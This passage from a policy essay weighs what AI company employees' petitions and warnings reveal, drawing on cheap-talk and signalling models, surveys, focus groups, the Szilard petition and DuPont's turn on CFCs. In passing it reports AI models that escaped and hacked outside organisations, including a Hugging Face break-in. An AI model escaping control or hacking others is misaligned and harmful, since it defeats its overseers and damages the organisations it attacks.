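This pattern has several exceptions. Right to Warn asked only for voluntary promises, yet it had thirteen signers, while more than a hundred people backed SB 1047, which would have been binding law. Some senior people have also supported strong requests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the Red Lines call, and Amodei's November outline goes well beyond the statement he signed in July.

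Conflict with the employer seems to explain some of these exceptions. The Right to Warn letter asked for little but criticised the signers' own companies, whereas two companies endorsed the July statement on its first day. The cases are too few to separate the effect of this conflict from other changes between 2023 and 2026, including in AI itself. Still, a government should not treat the fifteen names on the superintelligence statement as an estimate of how many staff privately want a ban.

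Politicians have quoted and endorsed these petitions. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction sentence to the European Parliament in September 2023 and proposed an international panel on AI. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the July statement a week after its launch. He also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", a demand not included in the statement. He mentioned the models that had escaped and hacked outside organisations before he mentioned the statement.

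Demonstrations of what AI can do may have influenced the US government more than signatures have. Axios traces the Trump administration's role as gatekeeper of new models to April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative, and in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from it when the speaker is an expert whose interests differ from the listener's.

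Suppose the danger from AI lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the value. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants them 0.1 stricter, because stricter rules would hold back its competitors. If the government believed whatever number the company reported, the company would add 0.1 to the true value. The government would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the company would add more, and precise numbers would soon be useless.

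A vaguer message can still be credible. The company says "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the government sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Below 0.3 it prefers the government's response to "low", and above 0.3 its response to "high". If the company wanted rules 0.25 stricter than the government did, the government could learn nothing from any message.

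Now suppose the company would lose from regulation and wants rules 0.1 looser. It says "high" only when the danger is above 0.7, so the government sets the strictness of its rules at 0.85. The same warning therefore justifies stricter rules when it comes from a company that would lose from them.

In reality, no company knows how dangerous its future AI systems are, and employees' interests can differ from their employer's. But the model helps explain why the 37 people who backed SB 1047 while working for companies that opposed it are more persuasive than you would expect from so few people. The model is harder to apply to Amodei, because his proposals would burden Anthropic in some ways and protect it in others.

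### What makes a sacrifice informative

An insider can do more than talk. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models employers who cannot tell productive job applicants from unproductive ones. Education in the model need not teach anything useful. As long as productive people find it easier, employers can require a level of education that only productive people think worth getting, and can then identify them by their degrees.

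An insider's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it is harder for self-serving insiders to make than for sincere ones. If both would make it equally readily, even a large sacrifice doesn't help a government tell them apart.

How strongly a financial risk signals concern also depends on the person's wealth. The equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI was 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. Risking the same sum would be a much weaker signal from a billionaire cofounder. A resignation can also bring fame, and a person who valued fame more than shares might resign without being worried about AI at all.

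To see how much these differences matter, suppose an official thinks an insider is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving, so the odds are 1 to 1. The percentages below are invented. The official updates the odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the two percentages.

| What the insider does | Sincere people who do it | Self-serving people who do it | New odds of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
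| Signs | 50% | 25% | 2 to 1 |
| Does not sign | 50% | 75% | 2 to 3 |
| Gives up equity | 5% | 0.5% | 10 to 1 |
| Keeps equity | 95% | 99.5% | 0.95 to 1 |

If the starting probability that someone is sincerely worried is 50 percent, a signature raises it to about 67 percent and giving up equity raises it to about 91 percent. Keeping equity lowers it only to about 49 percent, because nearly everyone keeps their equity, including most people who are sincerely worried. On these numbers, critics who ask why an alarmed engineer has not resigned are relying on very weak evidence.

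An employer's endorsement makes a signature less informative. If it raises the share who sign to 60 percent of sincere staff and 45 percent of self-serving staff, a signature moves the odds that the signer is sincere only from even to 4 to 3. That may be closer to the situation at Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026.

The official also shouldn't multiply 2 by 10 for someone who signs and then gives up equity. Anyone willing to give up equity would probably have signed anyway, so the signature adds little evidence. The two types are also a simplification, since many people are both worried about AI and keen to profit from it.

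### Sincere people can be wrong

Even if the official is certain that a signer is sincere, the signer could still be mistaken. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to join a frontier company, so its staff would include many worried people even if the danger were small.

Insiders are more reliable about some things than others. In a September 2026 blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He knows a great deal about how well OpenAI can monitor its models but less about his competitors' methods, and training models gives him no special insight into whether China would keep an agreement.

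Forecasts from inside the companies are also hard to check. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report that the US government commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI. Gladstone asked several technical staff at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. No such incident happened, but that was the most likely outcome even if 20 percent was right. The sample was small and informal.

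Researchers outside the frontier companies are a useful comparison. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI (Fortune, 2026). The survey took place before ChatGPT's release and before the chief executives signed their warning, so the respondents were not repeating the companies' 2023 publicity. Only about 17 percent of the researchers invited replied, though, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply.

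### Why a thousand signatures are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Suppose a sincere insider is 1.5 times as likely to be alarmed if the danger is great as if it is small. An official who starts with even odds that the danger is great would then move to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent, after hearing from one alarmed insider. If ten alarmed insiders had reached their conclusions independently, the official could raise 1.5 to the tenth power and get odds of about 58 to 1. With a thousand, it would be practically certain that the danger is great.

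Signers at the same company don't reach their conclusions independently. They use the same unreleased models, read the same internal documents and eat lunch together. If a thousand of them signed because of a single alarming test result, their signatures would be about as strong as evidence as the result itself, and an official would learn more by asking to see the result.

Survey statisticians have a formula for opinions that are partly correlated. If every pair among *n* people has opinions with correlation *r*, the group's average opinion is as precise as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand signers are equivalent to about ten independent people, and adding another thousand would hardly change that number.

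For this reason, a range of employers matters more than the number of signatures. The 62 Meta employees on the first evening's list probably add more than another 62 from Anthropic would have, since they work with different models and for a chief executive who did not sign.

thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the biggest names signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues and suspects the organisers concentrated on them. That is a sensible way to get attention, but it makes the list less representative of the workforce.

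### What surveys of staff can add

A survey of a random sample of staff would avoid selection bias if most of them replied. No frontier company or outside researcher seems to have published such a survey on whether staff want limits on AI.

AIWI has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions are mainly about which concerns staff could raise, what stops staff from raising them and how companies evaluate them. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI uses questions about everyday details of the industry to filter out impostors. AIWI has promised a report. The answers could show whether fear stops staff from signing petitions, but those who volunteer to respond are unlikely to be typical of all staff.

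An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), asked experts from AI labs, universities and civil society what AI companies should do. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. On average, they agreed with each of the 50 proposed safety practices, and almost all supported outside audits of models. This suggests broad agreement on the kind of testing that Amodei later wanted the law to require, but experts could agree with all 50 practices without saying which were worth a delay.

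### Do insiders persuade anyone?

The best test would randomly assign people to read versions of the same warning, for example one signed by engineers, one signed by professors and one unsigned. No such experiment with frontier AI staff appears to exist, so the evidence is indirect.

The closest evidence is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.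 Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from removing the executives. Participants in the July round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

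Chief executives may be poor messengers. In a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, reported by TechSpot, Altman had a trust rating of 31 percent, Musk 30 percent and Amodei 24 percent. Common Dreams (2026) describes the result as widespread distrust. Amodei had asked for more restraint than the other two, but this evidently did not make young people trust him more. The poll does not cover ordinary engineers, who might rate higher.

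Americans would also prefer people outside technology companies to make decisions about the development of very advanced AI. When a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should make them, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its questions call for some caution, but the result is not surprising.

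The subject of the warning matters as well as the messenger. The insiders' petitions concentrate on existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that this theme was the least effective in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective themes.

People can still change their minds when they hear the argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard and found that 60 percent of those who had known little about the subject rated the risk higher afterwards, and none rated it lower. The self-described experts who changed their minds all became less concerned. The study had no control group, and people who attend an event about existential risk are probably more open to the idea than most.

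LSE (2024) describes a larger experiment on legislators, though it did not involve company insiders. Researchers worked with an AI think tank to send randomly varied emails to about 7,300 US state legislators, inviting them to a webinar in December 2021. Emails that told a story engaged legislators about as well as those that offered expert information. An engineer's account of a frightening week at work might therefore get as much attention as a technical report. But the researchers measured clicks, registrations and attendance, not how legislators voted.

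Lack of public concern does not seem to be stopping governments from acting. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trump had rejected a slowdown the month before.

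### The Szilard petition

Insiders have warned a government about their own work before. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Harry Truman about the atomic bomb they had helped build. They asked him not to use it on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused to surrender. Szilard had softened an earlier draft to win wider support, as the organisers of AI petitions have done since.

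The signers had no financial stake in the bomb, and speaking up in a secret military project could have damaged their careers, so it is hard to think of a selfish reason for signing. But the petition moved slowly through the army's hierarchy, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, so it probably had no influence on his decision.

That month the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, also polled 150 of its scientists. Forty-six percent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Another 26 percent wanted a demonstration in the United States before any military use, 15 percent would have left the method to the armed forces, and 13 percent opposed using the weapon in that war. The poll included people who would never have signed Szilard's petition. Governments lack that kind of evidence about AI company staff.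 The poll's wording was ambiguous, however, since "military demonstration" could mean a bomb dropped on an empty area or on a city.

The comparison with AI is limited. A single government owned the bomb and could have decided not to use it. Germany, the competitor that had driven many of the scientists to join the project, had already surrendered, but AI companies are still racing. The scientists disagreed with Truman about strategy and morality, and knew less than he did about the war with Japan. They did not need to convince him that an atomic bomb was dangerous, whereas AI staff are asking governments to believe in a danger that is still mostly in the future.

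### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is a better precedent for a company that asks for limits on its own product. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted further regulation for years, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

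DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profit margins. DuPont was well placed to develop replacements, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were freely available. An international limit would create a market for the replacements. It would also bind European competitors, which an American law could not do.

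Critics say nearly the same thing about Anthropic, and in DuPont's case much of it was probably true. But the limit was also justified. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 condition by around 2040. If governments had rejected the protocol because DuPont stood to gain, many more people would have developed skin cancer.

DuPont's support was poor evidence that CFCs were dangerous, and governments did not have to rely on it. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. A panel led by NASA then reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Independent measurements changed the company's position, so a government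 that waited for DuPont to warn it would have acted too late.

Self-interest can still affect the details of a justified rule. Some of the replacements DuPont sold, called HFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. A necessary AI law could likewise contain a threshold or exemption that mainly helps the company that suggested it.

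CFCs were a much easier problem than AI. They accounted for only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company had something else to sell, whereas frontier AI companies have no substitute for more capable models. Officials could count the tonnes of CFCs that each country made and traded, but AI progress has no agreed unit. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, but a competitor can copy an AI model over the internet. No government thought CFCs would help it win a war, as some think AI could.
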